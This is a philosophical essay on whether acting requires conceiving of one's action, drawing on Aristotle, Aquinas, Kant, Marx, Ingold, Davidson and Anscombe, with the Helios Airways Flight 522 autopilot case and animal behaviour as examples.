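# Whether an agent must conceive of an action for it to count as the agent's doing

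## What a pilot does that an aircraft does not

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something. An agent is a being that can act, and an action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens in or to it. A woman acts when she walks to the window. She does not act when her bone marrow makes blood cells, which happens in her, or when someone pushes her, which happens to her. *On Action and Integration* (2025), a paper on the philosopher John Hyman's theory of action, distinguishes the last two cases. The woman is inactive when her marrow makes blood cells and passive when someone pushes her.

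Philosophers have long disagreed about the part thought plays in action. Many hold that something counts as an agent's own doing only if the agent somehow has it in mind. Others point to behaviour that looks like doing but involves little or no thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* begins with a fire burning a log, moves on to ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird, and ends with people knitting sweaters or protesting an injustice. The fire is active with respect to the log, but the cat acts in a sense that the fire does not. A tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle distinguishes what people do intentionally from both.

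### Four flights

Flight shows the same range within one kind of movement. An airliner in level flight stays up because its wings push air downwards and the air pushes back. Nothing in the airflow aims at keeping the aircraft up. If the aircraft slows, the lift falls, and nothing in the airflow acts to restore it.

An autopilot holding a heading behaves purposively. A sensor measures which way the nose points, a computer compares the measurement with the heading a pilot has selected, and motors move the control surfaces until the two match. When a gust swings the nose away, the autopilot brings it back. Behaviour is purposive in this sense if it keeps tending towards an outcome and adjusts when something disturbs it, whether or not anything represents the outcome.

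A swallow flying back to its nest also adjusts, and far more flexibly. It goes round a barn, dodges a hawk and returns to its course, and nobody selected its destination. Most people would say that the swallow is doing something in a fuller sense than the autopilot. It is harder to establish what goes on inside the swallow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports Kim Sterelny's argument that behaviour explained by desires can sometimes be explained equally well by drives. A desire is usually understood to represent the thing desired, whereas a drive can be a simpler mechanism that represents nothing.

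A pilot flying to Athens knows where she is going and can explain why she is making the trip. She turns the plane to line it up with the runway, and if fog closes the airport, she can consider whether to divert.

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. The pilot's idea of where the runway lies is a representation because she can be wrong about it. The autopilot's heading signal can also be wrong, for example if the sensor drifts by five degrees, so on a broad reading of this definition it represents the heading. Philosophers disagree about whether the broad reading is right.

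The pilot's flight is also an intentional action, meaning an action that the agent means to do, under at least one description. Suppose she lowers the landing gear over a suburb at dawn and the noise wakes a child. On a common view, "lowering the gear" and "waking the child" are two descriptions of one event. She meant to lower the gear but not to wake anybody, so the event is intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second, though waking the child is still something she did.

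Philosophers have mostly started with intentional agents such as the pilot. Elisabeth Pacherie objects in *Agency* (2026) that this starting point makes it hard to give any positive account of more elementary kinds of agency. The swallow is then described only in terms of the pilot's abilities that it lacks.

### Helios Airways Flight 522

On 14 August 2005, an autopilot kept a passenger flight on its route after both pilots were incapacitated. *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (2006), by Greece's Air Accident Investigation and Aviation Safety Board (AAIASB), reconstructs the flight. The Boeing 737 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus at 06:07 UTC, bound for Prague via Athens, with 121 people on board. The pilots did not notice that the cabin pressurisation selector was set to manual. The cabin lost pressure as the aircraft climbed. A warning horn sounded at about 12,000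 feet, and the captain radioed the airline about a take-off configuration warning and a cooling fault. His last exchange ended at 06:20, and some time later lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots.

The aircraft levelled off at 34,000 feet and followed the route stored in its flight management computer. At 07:12 a controller in Athens called to clear it for descent, and nobody answered. At 07:21 it passed the Kea radio beacon and began what looked like a standard approach to Athens airport, but it stayed at cruising height. It crossed the airport at 07:29 and turned right, as the procedure for an abandoned landing prescribes. It then returned to the beacon and entered a holding pattern, the circuit that aircraft fly while they wait to land, where it circled for over an hour. Two Greek fighter jets drew alongside, and at 08:32 one of their pilots reported that the captain's seat was empty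 and that someone in the first officer's seat was slumped over the controls.

At about 08:49, on the tenth circuit, the fighter pilot saw a man come into the cockpit and sit down in the captain's seat. The board concluded that he was a cabin attendant with a commercial pilot's licence. Within a minute or so the left engine ran out of fuel. The aircraft left the circuit in a descending turn and followed an uneven path at varying speeds and heights. The cockpit recorder picked up mayday calls that never went out over the radio. The right engine stopped ten minutes after the left, and at 09:03 the aircraft hit a hillside, killing everyone on board.

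For well over two hours, the aircraft flew to Athens and then circled nearby with no one conscious at the controls, as far as the evidence shows. It reached Athens because people had programmed the route. The automatic system held a course and a height but did nothing about the unanswered radio calls or the emptying fuel tanks. A conscious pilot would have taken either as a reason to do something else.

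The AAIASB took the uneven flight path in the last minutes as evidence that the man in the captain's seat was "making an effort to control the aircraft". The loss of an engine would have upset the flight path anyway, but the investigators also had the fighter pilot's sighting and the voice on the recorder. The aircraft had flown more steadily earlier, when nobody was trying to do anything, so steady flight is a poor guide to whether someone is acting. The word "control" doesn't settle the matter either, because people apply it to both phases. *Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the circling aircraft as "under automatic control".

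### Wittgenstein's subtraction

It is natural to think that Helios 522 kept flying but that the flight had lost something. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked a similar question about raising an arm. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he observed that when a person raises an arm, the arm goes up, and he asked what is left of the raising if the arm's going up is taken away. An arm can go up without its owner raising it, for instance when someone tickles a sleeper. Raising an arm therefore seems to be the movement plus some further factor, and the task would be to name that factor.

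According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all answered that a desire, a volition or an act of will causes the movement. In a modern version, an intention causes it. Conceiving of the action could easily be given the same role. One might suppose that the pilot's flying the aircraft to Athens consists of the aircraft's progress towards Athens plus her idea of flying it there.

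Wittgenstein's neighbouring remarks count against some obvious candidates for the remainder. One is the sensation of movement in the arm. Someone who is sure that she has raised her arm may say that she feels it, but her certainty that she raised it is the test of whether she has recognised the feeling correctly, so the feeling can hardly be how she knows. Another candidate is trying, but people do not usually try to raise their arms when they raise them. Wittgenstein offers only a modest positive mark, that "voluntary movement is marked by the absence of surprise". People who raise an arm do not exclaim that it is going up. Similarly, a passenger who has slept through the journey might be surprised to find herself over Athens, but the pilot would not be.

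Scholars disagree about whether Wittgenstein wanted an answer at all. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* attributes the question to an imagined interlocutor whom Wittgenstein goes on to reject, and calls it a category mistake, Gilbert Ryle's term for treating a thing of one logical type as if it belonged to another. Constantine Sandis took a similar line in *Wittgenstein & ‘Friends’ on Action and the Will*, a 2015 lecture for the British Wittgenstein Society. He found it absurd to ask at all how my raising my arm is related to my arm's rising, though he did not want to give up talk of willing altogether.

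Douglas Lavin's *Action as a form of temporal unity* (2016) gives a sharper version of the objection, which does not depend on what Wittgenstein meant. Lavin examines the inference that makes the subtraction look compulsory. My arm goes up whenever I raise it, and it can go up without my raising it, so raising it must be its going up plus something else. Lavin replies that whatever is red is coloured, and a thing can be coloured without being red, yet nothing except redness itself can be added to being coloured to get red. He calls the faulty step the "fallacy of analysis". He draws his alternative from Elizabeth Anscombe. On this view, an action is a distinctive kind of process, and the agent's reason is at work within the process rather than being a separate cause of it.

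The colour example shows only that a remainder need not exist, so there may still be one in the case of action. Even without a remainder, there can be necessary conditions. Nothing is red without being coloured, although red is not colour plus something else. Similarly, conceiving might be necessary for action without being a separable part of it. One can therefore ask whether an agent must conceive of what it does before deciding whether the subtraction makes sense.

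### What "conceiving" can mean

In the weakest sense of "conceive", to conceive of something one does is to have a state that represents the result the behaviour is to bring about. A swallow would qualify if something in it represented the nest as the place to get to, even if it had no notion of itself as flying.

To represent the act, the agent must also have a state that represents its own action as the means to the result. The pilot has such a state when she thinks of her left turn as her way of lining up with the runway.

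The most demanding sense is representing the reason, which means being aware of why one is acting and being able to assess that reason. Christine Korsgaard describes this ability in *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, where she says that human beings can evaluate what moves them to act and change their conduct accordingly. The pilot uses this ability when she learns of fog at Athens and asks herself whether keeping to the timetable is a good enough reason to press on.

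Conceiving of an action might likewise be necessary for different things. It might be necessary for doing anything at all. On Hyman's conception of action, the thinnest, to act is simply to cause a change, so a drop of acid acts on the skin it burns. It might be necessary for acting as an agent, where the whole creature does something and not merely a part of it. Or it might be necessary only for acting intentionally. *On Action and Integration* distinguishes all three. Being answerable, which means being open to a fair demand for justification and to praise or blame, is something further. It is easy to confuse with acting intentionally because, as O'Brien points out in *Intentional agency*, the intentional agents philosophers consider are usually also persons or moral agents, and the features that make them so draw the most attention.

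There are three senses of conceiving and four things it might be necessary for, which makes twelve questions, and one can consistently answer even closely related ones differently. If doing something is just causing a change, then the air that holds up a wing does something, although it doesn't represent an outcome, an act or a reason.

It is less clear what acting as an agent requires. Suppose a bird hits the windscreen and the pilot ducks. Ducking is one of Hyman's own examples of something a whole person does without intending it. The pilot had no time to consider why she was ducking, and she probably did not think of ducking as a means to anything. It is easier to believe that some state in her represented the result, her head being out of the way. One might conclude that agency requires representing the outcome but not the act. The swallow could be a counterexample even to that. If drives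 that represent nothing turned out to explain all of its flying, one would have to deny either that the swallow acts or that an agent must represent anything.

Intentional action seems to require the agent to represent what she is doing, since the pilot apparently cannot mean to lower the landing gear while having no idea that she is lowering it. But it may not require a reason that she could state or assess, because she may also hum a tune, and mean to hum it, without such a reason.

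The Helios pilots went through a preflight procedure and two checklists without recognising that the pressurisation selector was in the wrong position. The investigation did not aim to attribute blame, and lack of oxygen may have clouded the pilots' judgement later in the climb. In general, though, people hold professionals to account for what they overlook, and the complaint is then that the person did not have it in mind. Being answerable in such cases therefore cannot require representing the outcome or the act at the time, though it may require the ability to recognise and weigh reasons, even when the person fails to use it. Few people would demand that the autopilot justify circling until the fuel ran out.

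## Older arguments that acting for an end requires grasping the end

The ability to weigh reasons, which a pilot has and an autopilot lacks, is close to what Aristotle called choice. *Nicomachean Ethics* first separates voluntary acts from involuntary ones, because people praise and blame voluntary acts but tend to pardon involuntary ones. On Aristotle's definition, an act is voluntary if its moving principle lies in the agent and the agent is aware of the particular circumstances. If the wind carries a man somewhere, the moving principle is outside him. A man who lets off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it works does not know what he is doing, so he acts involuntarily, provided that he regrets it afterwards.

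Animals and children can meet both conditions. Aristotle says that they share in voluntary action, and he argues from this that acts done from anger or appetite cannot be involuntary, since otherwise no animal or child would ever act voluntarily. The awareness he asks for also does not seem to require reasoning. He remarks that whether this thing is bread is a matter of perception, and animals perceive.

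Choice requires more, because it is a desire, reached by deliberating, for something in one's power. To deliberate is to work back from an end to the first step one can take towards it. Animals have appetite and anger, but they do not choose. In Book VI Aristotle denies that sensation originates any action, because the lower animals "have sensation but no share in action". He says action originates in choice, which comes from desire and reasoning with a view to an end.

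Aristotle's word for action, *praxis*, is narrower than the English word, and he doesn't always keep to the narrow sense. He says in Book III that acts done on the spur of the moment are voluntary but not chosen, and that the incontinent man, who gives in to an appetite against his own better judgement, acts with appetite and not with choice. If all action began in choice, neither would count as action, yet Aristotle insists that what a man does from anger or appetite is his own action. His account of choice therefore shows at most that animals lack the deliberate kind of conduct that reveals character. It cannot show that they do nothing, because the incontinent man also acts without choice.

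Aristotle's *On the Motion of Animals* holds that animals move with some object in view and need both cognition and desire to start moving. A creature wants to drink, perceives or imagines that this is drink, and drinks at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) stresses that this account covers every animal that moves itself, from humans to the simplest insects. On its reading, the wanting and the perceiving trigger the movement, and Aristotle is not describing how anyone deliberates. Digestion falls outside the account because it involves neither cognition nor desire. A pounding heart also falls outside it, because it can involve cognition, such as a frightening thought, but no desire that the heart should pound. Both are movements of a part of the animal, not the whole animal.

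Aristotle compares animals to automatic puppets, in which one tiny movement releases levers and strings. In an animal, he says, perceptions, imaginings and ideas heat or cool the parts and make them swell or shrink. So the mechanism starts with a state that represents something. In the thirsty animal, that state represents the drink, but nothing in the example requires the animal to think of its walking as the way to reach it. Another of his examples does require this kind of thinking. A man needs a covering, reflects that a coat is a covering, and works back from the coat to what he must do first, so he has to think of each step as a means to the coat.

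### Aquinas's archer

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, turned this contrast into a distinction between two grades of knowledge. He sets it out in a part of his *Summa Theologiae* that New Advent publishes as *The voluntary and the involuntary*. His argument begins with what it takes for a thing to move itself:

1. Whatever acts or moves does so for an end.
2. A thing fully moves itself only if it contains the source of its moving *for that end*, as well as the source of its moving.
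3. Doing something for an end takes some knowledge of the end.
4. So if a thing has no knowledge of its end, the source of its moving for that end lies in something else, which has imprinted the direction on it.
5. Something else therefore moves such a thing, whereas a thing that knows its end moves itself.

Aquinas needs the second premise because of cases like a falling stone. Following Aristotle's physics, he thought that a stone falls because of a principle within it, but that it still doesn't move itself, because it doesn't know where it is going. His better-known illustration, in question 1 of the same part of the *Summa*, is an arrow, which heads for a definite target because an archer aims it. He compares the arrow to things that tend to an end without directing themselves.

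The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is doubtful. Aquinas applies it even to things that know nothing, so he has to place the knowledge elsewhere, ultimately in God. Someone who thinks that natural selection gave roots their tendency to grow towards water will say that roots are directed towards an end that nobody had in mind. Feedback devices raise a similar doubt about whether the knowledge has to be present while the thing is moving. If these cases are sound, purposive behaviour does not require a knower. It may still be true that an end is a thing's own only if the thing has some knowledge of it, but that needs a separate argument.

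Aquinas next asks whether animals act voluntarily, and he answers by distinguishing two grades of knowledge of an end. Imperfect knowledge is apprehending the thing that is in fact the end, while perfect knowledge also includes knowing it *as* an end and knowing how the means relate to it. Animals have imperfect knowledge through their senses and what he calls their natural estimative power, an inborn capacity to register things as useful or harmful. An animal moves towards its end as soon as it apprehends it, whereas a human being can deliberate about the end and the means, and then pursue it or not. Aquinas concludes that animals move voluntarily, but only imperfectly.

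An agent represents the outcome by apprehending the end, and represents the act by knowing how it relates to the end. Aquinas thus already distinguished the two weaker senses of conceiving, and he attributed the weaker of them to animals. However, what he calls perfect knowledge combines abilities that an agent might have separately. An animal could represent pressing a lever as its way of getting food and still be unable to ask itself whether the food is worth having. Aquinas does not show that whoever grasps how an act relates to its end can also hold back from acting, and such an animal does not obviously fit either of his two grades of knowledge.

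Aquinas also classifies animals differently in different questions. In question 1, beings with reason lead themselves to their ends and everything else is led, like the arrow. He explicitly includes animals that apprehend their end among the things that are led. In question 6, anything with some knowledge of its end moves itself. Question 12 suggests a way to reconcile these claims. There he allows that animals intend an end in the sense in which an arrow might, because instinct moves them to it, but he holds that only reason can direct a movement to an end. On this reading, a bee moves itself towards the flower but does not direct itself there. The comparison with the arrow therefore cannot prove that the bee does nothing, since the bee has some knowledge of its end, which Aquinas denies to arrows and stones.

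Aquinas's evidence about animals is weaker than his distinctions. *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals?* considers two objections. The first is that a sheep will eat one grass and refuse another, which looks like choosing. The second is that a hound that loses a stag where three roads meet will sniff at two of them, find no scent, and run down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas replies that nature fixes the sheep's appetite on one grass, and that the hound's cleverness comes from God's art, as the regular movement of a clock comes from the clockmaker's. He takes the fact that all members of a species act in the same way as a sign that animals do not reason. But this uniformity is weak evidence, because thirsty people everywhere drink, and they have the drink in mind when they do.

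Aquinas and Aristotle may also differ over who is answerable. Aquinas holds that praise and blame go only with perfect voluntariness, so animals deserve neither. Paul Carron reads Aristotle as allowing that children and animals can deserve praise and blame for what they cause through their own conscious activity, although they are not responsible over time. Aquinas does not require human beings to have actually thought about what they are answerable for. If a ship sinks because the helmsman has stopped steering, the loss is rightly attributed to him, provided that he could and should have steered. On Aquinas's view, even failing to consider something can be voluntary if the person could have considered it, so a helmsman can be answerable for a wreck he never thought about.

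### Kant on acting from the idea of a law

Immanuel Kant required more than a grasp of ends and means. In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws, that is, from principles. He calls this capacity the will. A falling stone conforms to the law of gravity without any idea of it. A woman who returns a borrowed book because she promised to applies a principle to her own case. Unlike the stone, she can also misapply her principle, or see that it applies and ignore it.

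Kant's principles include non-moral ones, such as the rule that whoever wills an end must also will the necessary means within her power. A pilot who diverts from a fogbound airport because she wants to land safely acts on a principle of this kind, and so she represents her reason as well as her act.

An animal could represent the water it is walking towards without representing any principle for walking there. So it does not follow that a bee does nothing, since an animal can do more than merely conform to laws without representing them. Kant himself accepted something close to this. In a note in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he says that although people use reason when they build, we may not infer that beavers do too. We may infer that animals act on representations and are not the machines Descartes supposed them to be. So in Kant's view, the beaver acts on some idea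 of its surroundings or of what it is after, but lacks a will.

In the same book, Kant remarks that people like to call a honeycomb a work of art, but bees do not base their work on any reasoning of their own, so strictly the comb is a product of their nature, and if it is art, the art is their creator's. As with Aquinas's arrow, the bee does the building and someone else has the reasons for it. Philosophers who now hold that human and animal agency differ in kind often draw on Kant, but these passages support a distinction between two kinds of doing, not between doing and mere happening.

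### Marx's architect and Ingold's builders

Karl Marx compares the honeybee with the architect in *The Labour-Process and the Process of Producing Surplus-Value*, chapter 7 of the first volume of *Capital* (1867). He grants that a bee building her cells puts many an architect to shame, but he places even the worst architect above the best bee because the architect "raises his structure in imagination before he erects it in reality". In his view, the labourer has already imagined the result when the work begins.

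Marx limits his subject to labour in a form that only human beings perform. In the same passage he mentions "primitive instinctive forms of labour" that resemble an animal's. He does not need to show that the bee does nothing, and his praise of her cells would make little sense if he believed that.

On the face of it, Marx credits the architect only with a picture of the result, and Aquinas allowed animals at least some apprehension of the outcomes of their acts. Marx appears to deny the bee even this, and he offers no evidence about bees. If a bee did have some image of the finished cell, the contrast as Marx first states it would disappear, but Aquinas could still say that the bee does not know how its work relates to the cell. Marx then adds the stronger condition that the worker has a purpose that governs how he works, and must subordinate his will to it, with close attention, for as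 long as the work lasts. This comes nearer to representing the act, and it would be much harder to establish in a bee.

In *The perception of the environment* (2000), the anthropologist Tim Ingold recalls a contrast much like Marx's that he once defended and later gave up. He compared a mollusc's shell, a beaver's lodge and a human house. The shell just grows, whereas the beaver works hard on its lodge. Yet he held that the beaver merely carries out a design that evolved by natural selection, while people author their own designs. His evidence was that beavers, as far as anyone knows, have always built the same kinds of lodge wherever they live. This is Aquinas's argument from uniformity with natural selection in place of the archer, and it has the same weakness.

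The view also implied that a person could make a tool without altering any material, and Ingold accepted this at the time. Suppose that someone needs to knock in a nail, has no hammer, and picks out a hard, flat stone that fits the hand. If making consists in having the design in mind, he has made a hammer just by imagining the stone as one. He did no work on the stone, which is a reason to doubt that imagining is what turns building into making.

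Ingold later replied that form comes from the work itself. In *On the Distinction between Evolution and History* (2002), he traces to Marx and Engels the orthodox view that animals may transform their surroundings but have no conception of their task. He answers that even where there is a building plan, the house arises from what the builders do. *The textility of making* (2009) gives cases without such a plan. A woodsman splitting timber lets the axe follow the grain, which formed as the tree grew. At Chartres cathedral, the master builder worked on site with teams of masons, who cut stones to the curves of wooden templates and laid them along lines marked with string. Nobody had planned the whole building, and the result was more like a patchwork quilt. Ingold places the turning point in the mid-fifteenth century, when Leon Battista Alberti described how an architect can settle the entire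 form of a building in the mind before work starts. If this history is right, Marx's architect is a fairly recent figure and a poor model for makers in general.

Chartres is a good counterexample to the claim that a maker must imagine the finished result beforehand, but it doesn't show that the masons worked without conceiving of anything. A mason with a template knew what shape his stone should have, and presumably everyone on the site knew that they were building a church. Ingold says that skilled workers bend their materials to an "evolving purpose" and combine them in anticipation of what might emerge. He compares them to a hunter on a trail, who must stay alert and keep adjusting his course. Workers whose purpose evolves still have a purpose at each stage. Ingold's cases show only that the conception need not be complete before the work starts. Marx's argument can do without that requirement,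 because a mason who knows what he is doing with a stone, and why, still differs from a bee that doesn't.

Ingold goes further and denies that people are agents at all. He had his students make kites and fly them outdoors. He concludes that neither the kite nor its flyer has agency, since both are caught up in currents of air and material. If he is right, neither the architect nor the bee is any more an agent than the breeze, and there is no difference between doing something and having it happen. But a builder who improvises is still the one building, so one can accept Ingold's account of the cathedral without accepting his conclusion about the kites.

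Ingold's more damaging point against Marx draws on an experiment in which James and Carol Gould trained foraging bees to fly to a feeder hidden from the hive by woods. They caught bees about to set out for it, carried them in an opaque container to a place well off their usual route, and released them. The feeder was out of sight from there too, yet the bees flew straight to it. The Goulds suggested that a bee works out where she is from landmarks and then heads for her goal, as a person would, although they doubted that this takes any thought or imagination. Ingold sees a double standard here, because psychologists treat the same feat in people as a complex skill. The result makes it plausible that the bee represents the place she is trying to reach, and if so, Marx was wrong to assume that a bee works with no end in view. It is weaker evidence about building honeycomb, because a bee might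 represent where the food is without representing the cell she is building.

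## Intention as the mark of an agent's act in Davidson and Anscombe

Aquinas, Kant and Marx compared people with arrows, beavers and bees. Donald Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe, who shaped much of the modern debate, instead asked which events in a person's life are things she does, and which of those she does intentionally. Both concluded that a person must have some idea of what she is doing, but Anscombe required considerably more than Davidson did.

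Davidson's "Agency" (1971), collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), begins by describing a morning. Someone practising the violin wakes him. He dozes, gets up, shaves and goes downstairs, turning off a light on the way. He pours some coffee, stumbles on the edge of a rug, and spills the coffee while fumbling for the newspaper. Shaving and spilling the coffee are things he did, whereas being woken and stumbling are things that happened to him.

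The grammar of a sentence does not show whether it describes an action. "I danced" and "I swooned" have the same form, but only dancing is normally something one does. A few verbs always describe actions, since nobody can lie or cheat without acting. Most can describe either an action or something that merely happens to a person, as in "he coughed" and "he rolled out of bed."

Nor can one simply say that a person's actions are the things he does intentionally, because people also do things by mistake. Davidson distinguishes three situations in which it is correct to say "I spilled the coffee":

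- He means to spill the coffee, and does. He spills it intentionally.
- He means to empty his cup, which he thinks contains tea. Spilling the coffee is his action, but he does not do it intentionally.
- Someone jiggles his hand. Spilling the coffee is not his action at all.

Davidson contrasts a man who spills his coffee thinking it is tea with one whose coffee spills because someone jiggles his hand. Only the first man intentionally empties his cup, and that same event is a spilling of coffee. Davidson therefore proposes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if what he did is intentional under some description.

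For example, suppose an officer aims a torpedo at a ship he takes to be the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. He did not mean to sink the *Bismarck*, but sinking it is his action because it is the same event as his attempt to sink the ship he was aiming at. If he instead presses a button to order tea and the button fires the torpedo, he has still sunk the *Bismarck*, because he pressed the button intentionally. But if a wave throws him against the button, he is not the agent, even though the ship sinks in the same way.

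The proposal also explains why mistakes are actions. Nobody can intentionally misread a sign, since misreading means failing to do what one was trying to do. But to misread a sign is to read it, and the reading is intentional.

Like the pilot who woke a child by lowering her landing gear, Hamlet does something that is intentional under only one of its descriptions. He intentionally kills the man behind the arras, who is Polonius, but he does not intentionally kill Polonius. But the killing is Hamlet's action however anyone describes it, provided that it is intentional under at least one description.

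### The accordion effect

A man moves his finger and flicks a switch, which turns on the light, brightens the room and alerts a prowler outside. The man did all of these things, including alerting the prowler, although he had no idea that anyone was there. As Davidson puts it, "an agent causes what his actions cause". The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect, because one can stretch an account of what someone did to include more and more of the results.

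Davidson argues that we can expand the description of an action to include its effects without expanding the action itself, though Feinberg and J. L. Austin sometimes wrote as if the action expanded too. When a queen moves her hand so as to pour poison into the king's ear, she does something that causes his death, and to do that is to kill him. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, and the poison does the rest. Her killing the king is therefore the movement of her hand, described by its effect. Davidson draws the surprising conclusion that, apart from mental acts such as deciding, all actions are bodily movements.

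Maria Alvarez and John Hyman reject this way of counting in *Agents and their Actions* (1998). They hold that when an agent does one thing by doing another, the two are typically not the same action. The accordion effect does not depend on which view is right, since someone who counts four actions in the light-switch example can still agree that the man alerted the prowler.

Because of the accordion effect, an agent can do far more than he has in mind. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson imagines putting down a coin at a Paris newsstand to pay for something. The coin turns out to be a drachma, and the vendor responds with some colourful slang. Davidson intended only to put down a coin, but he also put down a drachma and provoked the slang. The serious proposal is therefore that an agent must conceive of something he does at the start of such a sequence, from which the rest follows, since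 it would be absurd to require him to conceive of everything he does.

Davidson holds that the accordion effect applies only to agents and can therefore serve as a mark of agency. If Jones swings a bat, the bat hits a ball, and the ball breaks a window, then Jones broke the window. People don't say that the bat broke it, and when they say that the ball did, Davidson takes them to mean that the ball's motion caused the breakage.

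The accordion effect is a weak test of agency. If a storm brings down a tree that blocks a road and holds up an ambulance, it is good English to say that the storm held up the ambulance. Davidson can call that shorthand, but only by relying on a prior view of which things are agents. The effect does not always hold for people either. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, it does not follow that Jones shot Clifford, and Davidson leaves open whether Jones killed him. Davidson concedes that the test works only in some cases and that it does not explain what makes the original movement an action.

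### From persons to agents

Davidson thinks an event is intentional under some description only if the agent knows what he is doing under some description. One difficulty is that people know very little about how they move. Roderick Chisholm pointed out that a man who moves his finger makes certain events happen in his brain, but denied that making them happen is something the man does. Davidson disagrees, because he thinks a man who raises his arm intends to do whatever his body must do for the arm to go up, and knows that he is doing it. The brain events are part of what his body must do, so he knows about them under that description, even if he knows nothing about brains.

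Tying shoelaces raises a similar problem, since few people could say how their fingers move. Davidson accepts that a movement is a person's action only if she can conceive of it as distinct from its effects. But he thinks this condition is easy to meet, because she knows she is moving her body in just the way required to tie her laces. This is a thought about what she is doing to produce a result, so she represents the act as well as the outcome.

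Davidson admits that such descriptions are trivial, and says their triviality guarantees that there will always be one. But a philosopher can supply a description that the person tying her laces never uses. She may be thinking only of the laces, or of catching a train. To show that she represents her act, one would need evidence that the description captures something in her, such as her readiness to say "I'm tying my laces" or to start again when the knot slips.

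With this requirement in place, one can set out an argument that agency requires conceiving:

1. A person is the agent of an event only if what she does is intentional under some description.
2. What she does is intentional under some description only if she knows, under some description, what she is doing.
3. To know what she is doing under a description, she must conceive of it in that way.
4. So a person is the agent of an event only if she conceives of what she does under some description.
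5. What holds of persons in this respect holds of all agents.
6. So an event is an agent's doing only if the agent conceives of it under some description.

Davidson asserts the first two premises, and the third is hard to deny. Alvarez and Hyman deny the first because they think some human actions are not intentional under any description. But even if we accept the first four lines, they only tell us about people. The fifth line extends the claim to agents in general without any support from the earlier lines.

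Davidson's wording makes the step from persons to agents in general easy to miss. He begins by asking about events in the life of a person, and he states his criterion first for "a man" and then for "a person", but elsewhere in the essay he writes of action and agency without that restriction. His agents are all human adults, and the things he contrasts with them include a bat, a ball and a brick. A swallow or a cat would have been a better test, because it is neither a person nor an inanimate object. In other work he argued that creatures without language have no beliefs, but that is a separate argument.

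One could try to support the fifth premise with Davidson's account of what makes an action intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, Davidson's 1963 account holds that a pair of mental states both justifies an action from the agent's point of view and causes it. For example, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes that he can get one there. Larry might also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Davidson argues that if Larry goes for the haircut, that is his reason because the desire and belief about the haircut caused him to go, and those about the soda did not.

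On this account, the belief represents Larry's act as a means to what he wants. Any creature that acts intentionally in this sense must therefore represent its act, whether or not it is a person. But this supports the fifth premise only if every agent acts for reasons of this kind, which is part of what the argument was supposed to establish. The causal account also has trouble with states that cause the right movement in the wrong way, as when a climber's wish to be rid of his partner's weight unnerves him so much that he lets go of the rope.

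### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Davidson credits Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) with the point that one action can have many descriptions. Philip Clark, in his review of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* (2011), observes that readers in the following decades understood her philosophy of action largely through Davidson's selective reconstruction. His reconstruction left out much of what she said about the agent's own understanding.

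For Anscombe, intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If someone asks a man why he is standing on a hosepipe and he says "I didn't know I was", he rejects the question, and he is not standing on the hosepipe intentionally. Someone who answers "No particular reason" still accepts the question, so the pilot who hums a tune for no particular reason hums it intentionally.

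Anscombe's main example is a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Someone has poisoned the source. The man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is operating the pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is replenishing the water supply, and if he knows about the poison and means to use it, he may add that he is poisoning the people in the house. In Anscombe's view, he is performing one action that is intentional under four descriptions.

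The man is also, among other things, casting a shadow on the ground and wearing out the soles of his shoes. If he is unaware of these things, he will reject the question of why he is doing them. He will also reject the question of why he is poisoning the household if he does not know about the poison. In that case he is still poisoning them, but not intentionally.

Each answer gives a wider description of what the man is doing than the last, and what he does under the narrower description is his means to what he does under the wider one. Jian Ma (2021), in *Agency in Compound Action*, follows Anton Ford in pointing out that asking "How?" traces the same order in reverse. An observer who wants to explain the pumping asks why the man is doing it, while the man has to work out how to poison the household and gets from there to the pump.

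Eventually the answers may stop describing what the agent is doing now. Anscombe notes that someone might say "I am going to London in order to make my uncle change his will", but would hardly say on the train "I am making my uncle change his will". The less we can take success for granted, the more natural it is to state the end only as a purpose.

Anscombe also holds that an agent does one thing in order to bring about another only if he treats the objection "But if you do that, it won't happen" as incompatible with his having that intention. If someone convinces the man that his pump is not connected to the house, he may go on pumping for the exercise, but he can no longer be pumping in order to poison anybody. The connection does not have to be real, as long as the agent believes in it. As Ma recounts, Anscombe mentions a crowd in Dublin who believed that Jonathan Swift could delay an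 eclipse by issuing an order. Someone who shared that belief could intelligibly issue such an order for that purpose. Anscombe's account thus requires an agent who acts for a further purpose to represent his act as a means to it.

### "The cause of what it understands"

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, Anscombe uses a shopper's list as a model of how practical thought relates to action, and a detective's list as a model of how other thought relates to what it describes. The detective follows the shopper round a shop and writes down everything he takes. The two lists might be identical, but they serve different purposes. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, he should correct his list. But if "butter" is on the shopper's own list, the mistake is in what the shopper did, and he can't put it right by changing the list to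 "margarine".

Anscombe's example shows that conceiving of an action need not mean reporting it to oneself. Both lists represent the contents of the basket, and either can fail to match them, but the shopper's list sets the standard that the contents should meet. Anyone who looks for an agent's conception of her act only among her beliefs about what is happening treats that conception as a record, like the detective's list.

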